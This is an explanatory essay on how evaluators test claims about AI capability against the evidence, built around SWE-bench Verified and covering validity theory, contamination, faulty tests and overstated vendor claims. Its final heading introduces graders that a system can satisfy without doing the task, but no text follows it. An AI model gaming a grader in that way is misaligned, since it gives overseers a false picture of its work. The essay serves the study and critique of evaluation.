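# How experts challenge claims about AI capabilities that go beyond the evidence

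## What a capability claim says beyond its evidence

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task, including in cases no one has observed. Companies make such claims when they release models, researchers make them in papers, and investors, employers and governments act on them. The evidence is usually narrower than the claim, and may be a test score, one impressive result, or a rising line on a chart. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have developed several checks for finding this gap, and one ordinary claim is enough to introduce most of them: a model solves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so it can do a software engineer's work.

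That sentence goes from a measurement to a claim about work that nobody measured. To judge whether the measurement supports the claim, a reader has to know what the test consists of.

### What the score records

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* (SWE stands for "software engineering") as a more realistic test than the short programming puzzles then in use. They drew its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a program file "issues" there, mostly bug reports, and programmers answer with "pull requests", which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers accept or refuse. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and came with tests, small programs that run part of the code and check the result. At least one test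 had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks, of which Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96%.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each one, and threw out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but never the tests. After the model has edited the code, a grading program runs one set of tests to check that the problem is gone and another to check that nothing else broke. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

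A score of 80% therefore means that the edited code passed its tests on 400 of the 500 tasks. It does not show which 400, whether the code was readable, or whether the maintainers would have wanted it. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that 455 of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, so a model could in principle reach 80% without solving any longer ones. Real results are less lopsided. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests other companies' models, gives Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exactly 80%. That model solved 90% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 78% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, 52% of those between one and four hours, and one of the three longest. By September 2026 the top score on the page was 97%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. A score of 97% can be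 read the same way, since the tasks have not changed.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The model is the trained network, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a file on its own. The software around it during a test (its prompts, tools, memory and retries) is the harness, also called a scaffold. The score measures the model and harness together, so the claim that "the model solves 80%" leaves out the harness. In the runs by Vals AI, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a minimal harness and 76.4% with Codex, the coding tool made by the model's developer. Scores for older models varied far more. On an easier subset of the original benchmark, OpenAI found published GPT-4 scores ranging from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it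 runs the test, that results improved significantly when it upgraded its harness, test environments and usage limits in February 2026.

A capability is what a system can do across a whole kind of task, including tasks nobody has set it. People infer it by extrapolating from the tasks they have seen the system perform to those they haven't. There is nothing inherently wrong with this, and a driving test would be useless without it. People disagree about how far they can extrapolate from a given score.

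### Five extensions

A claim can stretch the same 80% in at least five directions:

1. To further items of the same kind: the model can fix most similar issues in similar projects.
2. To the ability in the test's name: the model is good at software engineering.
3. To real work: a company could give the model an engineer's job.
4. To general intelligence: a machine that programs this well is close to being able to think about anything.
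5. To future models: scores have risen fast, so next year's models will do whatever is left.

The running example combines the first three of these claims without stating any separately. Each needs its own evidence, and that evidence varies a good deal in quality.

A capability claim is easiest to support when it extends only to more tasks like those tested. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the benchmark's tasks were narrow. About 87% were bug fixes, nearly half came from one project (Django, a framework for building websites), and half dated from 2020 or earlier. They still concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That is a useful capability and a fair reading of the score. The scores are weaker evidence about a company's private code,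 since models have very probably trained on these public projects, and weaker still about badly described problems, which the benchmark's screening deliberately removed.

Software engineering covers much more than bug fixes, but only 9% of the tasks ask for new features and 4% for reorganising existing code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5% of the tasks on that harder benchmark, and 29.1% when the scoring also took account of design and taste. The same model had scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 scored well below Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder test it led on the basic measure, with 56.8%, but trailed when taste was included. If these scores all measured a single software engineering ability, the order of the models should be steadier. The harder test comes from a vendor,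 and the harnesses may differ, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a direct test of how benchmark results carry over to real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that their own projects had merged, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the score based on the maintainers' decisions was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

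The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have far surpassed, and each model had one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that a human programmer normally gets. The size of the gap may well be out of date, but passing the tests is still different from producing a change that the project would accept. An accepted change is also only part of a programmer's job. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the same point about law in The Markup's 2024 news investigation, *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. A model had passed the bar exam, he noted, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

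Claims that extend a result to general intelligence tend to appear in announcements. In January 2021, Microsoft described its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as a milestone toward general AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) distinguishes three uses of the word "generalises". People apply it to a system that works on data its developers did not use in building it, to an algorithm that can be trained for many different tasks, and to a hoped-for algorithm that would learn as flexibly as a person. Success on fresh coding tasks is evidence that a system generalises to new data, but it is very little evidence of the flexible learning implied by a claim about general intelligence.

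Claims extended to future models have a mixed record on this benchmark. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the dataset. By September the top score was 97%, so the slow stretch was not a plateau, and those who expected the score to keep climbing were right about the score. But the score cannot exceed 100%, and its rise gives no information about tasks that were not in the test.

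### Earlier forms of the objection

Much of this predates language models. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the progress since then for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each begun with dramatic success and then met unexpected difficulty. Researchers on machine translation had quickly built mechanical dictionaries and thought they would soon have a working translator. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quoted, explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

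In this account, the underlying mistake was to assume that all thinking lies on one continuum, so that any gain brings the goal nearer. Climbing a tree brings a man closer to the moon, but he can't reach it that way. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, using Bar-Hillel's term. The argument works well against anyone who treats early success as sufficient evidence of eventual success. It is less useful for predicting which methods will stop making progress, because researchers usually can't see a method's limit in advance.

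In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called such labels wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. He added at the end that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls.

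In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the complaint from programs to tests. She pointed to benchmarks with "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding" in their titles, and to the headlines that followed, such as one announcing that computers were getting better than humans at reading. McDermott's remedy also works on the running example. If the benchmark were called "500 Python issues", the claim would be that a model solved 80% of 500 Python issues and so can do an engineer's work, and most readers would ask for the missing steps.

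*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examined how such collections are put together. Its title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, resembled this museum. GLUE's makers had asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received about 30, and cut them down partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. They did not use a theory of language to choose the tasks. Raji and colleagues argued that adding more tasks would not help, because any finite collection has a particular scope. They did not dispute that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-described tasks.

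SWE-bench Verified includes only fixes that came with tests a computer could run. Brand and Denain point out that this requirement favours small, isolated bugs.

In 2024, Mitchell responded to a *Nature* headline saying that AI now beat humans at basic tasks. Doing better than people on a benchmark named after an ability, she wrote in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, is not the same as doing better at that ability. The test items, or close relatives of them, may have been in the training data. The system may have found a shortcut, like the skin-cancer classifier that relied partly on whether a ruler appeared in the photograph. And a system's test score may not correlate with its performance elsewhere the way a person's does.

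Some researchers go further. The language-model researcher Yanai Elazar told the journalist Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that a good result on a dataset shows only good performance on that dataset. Taken literally, this means that a result can't be extended even to similar items, in which case no test would be worth running. Brand and Denain's reading is more defensible because they specify what kind of task the score extends to.

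### Who makes the challenges, and their interests

Companies benefit when people read benchmark scores generously. The Markup described scores as a way to impress consumers and investors as well as fellow researchers. It cited Google's chief executive, who announced that a Gemini model was the first to outperform human experts on a widely used multiple-choice test. A Google spokesperson replied that the company discloses in its research papers that benchmarks are not foolproof, but far more people hear the announcement than read the papers.

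Staff at AI laboratories also make some of the best-informed challenges, since they can inspect their own models and pay for large audits. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, but in 2026 it published evidence that the benchmark had faulty tests and that models had been exposed to its material during training. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to stop too. When a company drops a benchmark, it also changes where others can compare its products, and outsiders can use the published evidence to judge that decision.

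Academics such as Mitchell and Bender do not sell models, but they have public positions to defend. Bender holds that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and it is hard to see what score would change her mind about general intelligence. Independent evaluators depend on their reputation for accuracy, but a group that has built a harder test benefits when the old one looks too easy. Specialists in the relevant field, like the maintainers in METR's study, know best what acceptable work looks like, but the claim may also call their own jobs into question. METR hid the authorship of each change from its reviewers, partly to deal with this sort of problem. Such interests are a reason to examine someone's evidence more closely, but pointing them out does not answer that evidence.

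### Claims of inability

"Language models cannot do a software engineer's work" is also a capability claim, and it needs evidence for the cases nobody has observed. Low scores can mislead too. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the Verified version. OpenAI screened the original tasks and found many close to impossible for anyone, which partly explains the gap. A sceptic who quoted the 16% as the model's limit would have been extrapolating from a defective test.

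Early critics also made claims that went beyond their evidence. Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten years were far too few. But he also wrote that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do and that translating natural language was entirely beyond them, and computers later became able to translate. Anyone can support the claim that a score does not show a model can do a job by pointing to what the test left out. The claim that the model cannot do the job needs more support, including serious attempts to make it succeed. METR made only the first kind of claim. It reported that maintainers would refuse about half of the changes that passed the tests, and added that better prompting might well fix many of the problems the maintainers had found.

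## Writing the claim out as a chain of inferences

The software claim goes from 400 solved tasks to an engineer's job in a single sentence. Anyone who wants to challenge or defend it should first write out the inferences in between, one per line, and ask what supports each. Psychologists and educational researchers developed this method for exams and aptitude tests decades before anyone tested a language model.

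### Validity belongs to the interpretation

According to Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, validity is a property of how people interpret a test score and act on it, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give a medical example. Results of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and lead to needless biopsies. Doctors still use it to follow patients after treatment.

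Messick named two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or the scores may depend on something else. For example, a science test that is hard to read lowers the marks of people who know the science but read poorly, and pupils score higher on a reading test if they have seen the passage before. SWE-bench Verified could have both problems, because its tasks are mostly bug fixes and they come from projects that models have very probably trained on.

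Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, turned this view into a procedure. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that researchers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but much less on which evidence a particular case needed. He proposed setting out the interpretation as an argument, whose details then determine what evidence to look for. Cook and Hatala describe his later version, which has four inferences. When a trainee doctor performs a procedure on a simulator, the examiner infers that the mark reflects what the trainee did (scoring), that the trainee would do about as well on other simulated cases (generalisation), that the same would hold with real patients (extrapolation), and that this performance is good enough to justify a decision such as ending the training (decision). Any one of these inferences can fail while the others hold.

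Cook and Hatala advise listing the assumptions before looking at the evidence, ranking them by how doubtful they are, and testing the most doubtful first. Even a large amount of evidence for one link does not support another. Kane's method does not prescribe the same links for every case, so two careful people can break up the same claim differently. *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in the health professions, notes that critics have called this flexibility impractical.

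### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adapted these ideas to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might conclude from this that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues think the textbook claim may be reasonable, since both kinds of problem use overlapping techniques. The claim about reasoning requires a much bigger leap, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

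The two claims also differ in kind. Anyone can measure accuracy on textbook questions directly, and psychologists call such a thing a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract ability that people have to infer from measurements. For the step from olympiad problems to reasoning, Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, each with its own question:

- Content validity: do the problems cover enough of what reasoning involves?
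- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with some accepted outside measure, or predict it? Predictive validity is the part of this that concerns later outcomes.
- Construct validity: does solving the problems capture all the components of reasoning, and nothing else? If so, scores should go together with other measures of reasoning and not with measures of unrelated things, such as memorisation.
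- External validity: does success carry over to other settings, such as textbook questions in a different format?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people rely on the score? Developers who concentrate on olympiad problems might neglect other kinds of reasoning.

Which of these inferences needs the most work depends on the claim. Someone who says only that the system will solve further olympiad problems mainly has to show that the tested problems were representative. The textbook claim needs evidence of criterion validity, which researchers can get by giving a range of systems both sets of questions and checking whether the scores correlate. If they do, a university could use olympiad scores to predict linear algebra scores without settling what mathematical reasoning is, although someone making the claim about reasoning would have to settle that.

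So a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Salaudeen and colleagues show this with GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Its scores are fairly direct evidence for the claim that AI systems can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but much weaker evidence for the claim that they have general reasoning abilities that go beyond human specialisms. Even so, one developer's results table, which Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce, lists GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

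### What benchmark makers usually supply

The people who build a benchmark are in the best position to say what its scores mean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark builders do this. The researchers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers reviewed these by hand and kept 445, each of which presented a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

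For every article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks used to measure it, the scoring, and the claims made from the results. Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

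The later steps were no stronger. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever datasets were readily available. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

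These percentages are imprecise. Two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified. Still, such errors are unlikely to turn 16% into a majority.

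Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks, and a reader can use them as questions to ask about an existing one:

1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. A strict answer format, for instance, can cost a model marks for reasons unrelated to the ability.
3. Choose tasks that represent the full range. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles larger ones.
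4. State the limitations of any reused data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, for example by keeping some questions secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring are evidence of the ability.

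Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems whose makers described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. It does well on several points, since its makers wrote new problems, had people check them, and reported results over multiple runs. Bean and colleagues conclude that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that its makers should have been clearer where they moved from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

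### Whether the links join up

A claim can fail even when each inference in its chain has support. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined after it. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds first examined after that date. Nobody thinks emeralds are grue, but the observations alone don't rule it out.

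Benchmark results have the same problem, but their rival hypotheses are much easier to believe. A model that answers a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions that come with the relevant documents, or only at spotting patterns in familiar sources. For the software claim, the model may be able to fix software bugs in general, or only short, well-described ones, or only those in public Python projects that it saw in training. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified fits all of these hypotheses, and so would the same score on another 500 tasks of the same type. To separate them, evaluators have to change the suspected condition, for example by testing the model on private code.

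Reynolds's main subject is the joins between links. A laboratory tests a model, a company tests a product, an academic studies how people check its output, and somebody later puts the results together as if each study began where the previous one ended. A shared phrase can hide the gap. The benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm does "legal tasks", so the score seems to apply to the firm. Reynolds proposes comparing five things at each join:

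- the object: a bare model, a product built on it, or a document that a lawyer has corrected;
- the population: the rule that decides which cases count;
- the conditions: the prompts, tools, databases and instructions in use;
- the outcome: what exactly the study counted;
- the period: the dates and the versions of the system it covers.

If one of them differs, the argument needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Reynolds gives an example with two sound studies. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the documents come with the question. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that looks up its own documents. The checked memos could still be unreliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the product misses an important case in 20% of its searches,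 and nothing in the memo reveals the omission, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both percentages are correct.

Even when all five match, the combined prediction can be wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (sound or defective) and Z the state of the memo after review. The chance of a defective memo at a given score is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

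where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of review usually supplies P(Z | D), the chance that a draft defect survives for all systems taken together. Using it in the formula is safe if the benchmark score makes no difference to how well reviewers catch errors. In Reynolds's example it does make a difference, because high-scoring systems mostly omit relevant cases, which reviewers rarely notice, while low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch.

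An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The strong system produces 10 defective drafts, and reviewers catch 6 of them. The weak system produces 50, and reviewers catch 48. Overall, the reviewers catch 54 out of 60, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that one defective memo will get past review for the strong system and five for the weak one. In fact four get through for the strong system and two for the weak one, so the strong system's final memos are worse.

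### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

Companies that sell legal research tools made this kind of inference in their advertising. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false information, and courts have penalised lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had made up. The companies' new tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in its Westlaw database.

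Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that the companies had published no evidence for these statements, and tested the tools themselves. They wrote more than 200 legal queries, registered them in advance so that they could not change them to suit the results, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of the queries, and Westlaw's, the worst, on about a third. The LexisNexis tool answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42% accurately. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

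GPT-4 did worse without retrieval, so a claim that the tools reduced hallucination would have been sound. The companies instead went from a fact about a component (it searches a reliable database) to a claim about the answers, with no observations to link the two. A tool can still use a genuine document that is wrong for the question, as the LexisNexis tool did in one trial query when it applied a standard for abortion law from a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The promise about "linked legal citations" may be true if it means only that the links lead to real documents, but a lawyer would reasonably take it to mean more. The rates are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current products.

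Reynolds works through an imaginary case to show what better evidence would look like. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model, and an employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built on it that would search the firm's database and draft a memo, which a lawyer would check line by line. The firm wants to use the product to answer whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. It tests the product on 200 past requests of each type. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The firm decides in advance to accept the product for a type of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the checked memos are defective, and if no untraceable citation gets through.

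The claim "It is good at employment law" would have covered three different outcomes in the invented results. Of the 200 termination drafts, 38 have defects, and only one memo still does after review. The upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm has support for that use. When irrelevant cases are planted among the search results, two memos are still defective after review and the limit rises to 3.11%, which leaves it unclear whether the evidence supports the use. For notice periods, 18 memos are still defective after review, two of them with untraceable citations, and the claim fails.

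These findings don't depend on the developer's score. By running its own trial, the firm avoids having to infer practical performance from the benchmark. The trial doesn't make that inference any more certain, because the firm tested only one system and can't tell whether systems with higher scores do better on its requests. For a firm with a single decision to make, running its own trial is often the better choice.

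Reynolds acknowledges that good local trials are expensive, that nobody can list every difference that might matter, and that a developer can keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Reynolds suggests lighter checks where less is at stake. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the audit make better decisions than those who don't.

### Whether the method explains what a capability is

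Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether checking inferences is enough. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that Kane and Messick explain well what can be inferred from a score but say too little about what the score measures. Readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense. They expect a person who reasons well to have related abilities, and they will expect the same of a model.

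Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes some well-known disagreements about whether current AI is intelligent to people using one word for different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency. Two people who mean different things by "intelligent" could agree on every inference in the chain and still disagree about the conclusion.

Freiesleben would begin with a nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It is a map of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities, and these relations define the ability. For reasoning, he borrows a map from research on human intelligence that divides reasoning into tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. He adds the predictions that reasoning scores correlate with working memory and are independent of emotional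 intelligence. Researchers would build a test for each part, run many models, and check whether the scores relate as predicted. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the tests or the map would be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, though he accepts that a map of human abilities may not fit language models. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scores of different models have this sort of structure.

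Reynolds replies that the audit is not meant to define reasoning or show that a model has it. Anyone who claims that a model reasons needs the kind of evidence Freiesleben describes. But even a perfect map would not show that a model still performs well inside a product, or that lawyers catch its mistakes. Researchers need separate observations to support those links, and they can make them without first agreeing on what reasoning is.

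Both are right, but about different claims. An employer who wants to know whether a model's code is acceptable can examine the code without defining software engineering ability. But if a developer announces that its model has "graduate-level reasoning", that term needs a definition, and Freiesleben is right that listing the inferences won't provide one. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical abilities usually need a network of this sort.

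### The software claim, link by link

The software claim contains at least six inferences. Another analyst might divide it differently.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The code passed its tests on 400 tasks, so the model fixed those 400 issues | Programmers inspect a sample of the changes and find that they work | Tests that let wrong or partial fixes through |
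| It fixed those issues, so it can fix most issues like them | A similar score on fresh issues that postdate the model's training | A sharp drop on the fresh issues |
| It can fix such issues, so it is good at software engineering | Good results on new features, redesigns and vague requests | Poor results on those tasks |
| It did this in the test harness, so it will do it with a company's tools and code | Good results on private code with the company's own tools | A large fall when the tools or the code change |
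| Its changes pass tests, so engineers would accept them | Reviewers who don't know the author accept them as often as human work | Reviewers reject them much more often |
| It completes separate tasks, so it can do the job | A long trial that covers all the duties of the post | Essential duties it can't perform, or supervision that costs more than the work is worth |

The available evidence supports some links better than others. Near-perfect scores support the second link for small issues in public Python projects, though possible contamination weakens that support. Results on harder benchmarks count against the third link. METR's study of maintainers counts against the fifth, at least for the models it covered. Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about the last link.

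Critics of the claim can also make inferences that the evidence doesn't support. Claude Opus 5 passes 97% of the tasks, and maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Together, these results don't establish that about half of what Claude Opus 5 writes is unusable, because METR tested older models on changes to only a few of the benchmark's projects. The object, the period and the population are all different. The rejection rate may also depend on the model, just as the reviewers' catch rate did in the legal example. To support this criticism, someone would have to ask maintainers to review code that Claude Opus 5 writes.

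A company that only wants to know whether a model can handle the company's own bug reports doesn't need most of the table. It can give the model a batch of recent reports, mix the results with its engineers' fixes, and have other engineers review them all without knowing who wrote which. That would answer the question for one company, one model and one set of tools. But the company would still have no evidence for the last row, which it would need if it were thinking of leaving a post unfilled.

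## Checking that the score itself is sound

The first step in the software claim is the inference from "the code passed its tests on 400 tasks" to "the model fixed those 400 issues". This step can fail, although automatic marking makes it look the safest. The model may have seen the answers in training, the tests may be faulty, or the company may have published the best of several runs. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and withdrew its support for it eighteen months later because of faults like these.

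### Contamination

Test material easily gets into training data when both come from public websites, as they do with SWE-bench. Few people outside an AI lab can search its training data, so outsiders mostly infer this contamination from how a model behaves.

Evaluators can test for memorisation by writing new questions after the model's training has ended, meant to match the old ones in kind and difficulty. If the model scores 90% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Evaluators can check the difficulty by giving both sets to people. If human scores also fall by 15 points, the difference in difficulty can account for the whole drop. Once published, the new questions can leak into the next model's training data, so evaluators have to write another set to test that model.

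An easier method is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems for this purpose, according to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Scores can drop after the cutoff even if the model did not see the earlier questions in training, because the later problems may be harder or may involve a new version of some software that the model has never seen. A steady score doesn't rule out that the model saw the later questions too, because developers may go on training a model after its stated cutoff.

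Evaluators can also check whether a model reproduces details that it would be very unlikely to produce without having seen the task in training. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, correct fix and tests, then gave it 15 turns to draw out such details from three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's prompts could have given away the answers and caused false positives, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

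All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, returned the corrected line of code from Django. That line has been in Django's public code for years, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the models recalled, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how many points it added to the best score. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it was therefore partly an extrapolation.

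Some tasks give stronger evidence because their tests require something the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the code had to accept a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Whether this sort of knowledge spoils a result depends on what the result is used to claim. An employer would want a Django programmer to know Django's release notes. A model that knows them will be more useful for work on Django, but it will have no such advantage with a company's private code.

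### Faulty answer keys

OpenAI also audited the tests. It chose 138 of the 500 tasks and had at least six software engineers review each one. Its o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of those tasks, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description left out. One issue, for example, called for a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the task described only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

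OpenAI found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. Those 82 were 59% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks it didn't audit may also have faults, including tests that let bad fixes through.

OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 97%, so it failed about 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The score alone doesn't show whether the model learned the missing details in training, whether it worked them out from the surrounding code, or whether the faults were milder than OpenAI thought.

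When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from Scale AI. OpenAI's probe had found contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. By the time OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the replacement after less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post to July 8.

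Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro made tasks too easy. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't name a replacement, but it asked for purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers, because programmers write ordinary bug reports and tests for their colleagues, not as exam questions.

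### Graders that a system can satisfy without doing the task

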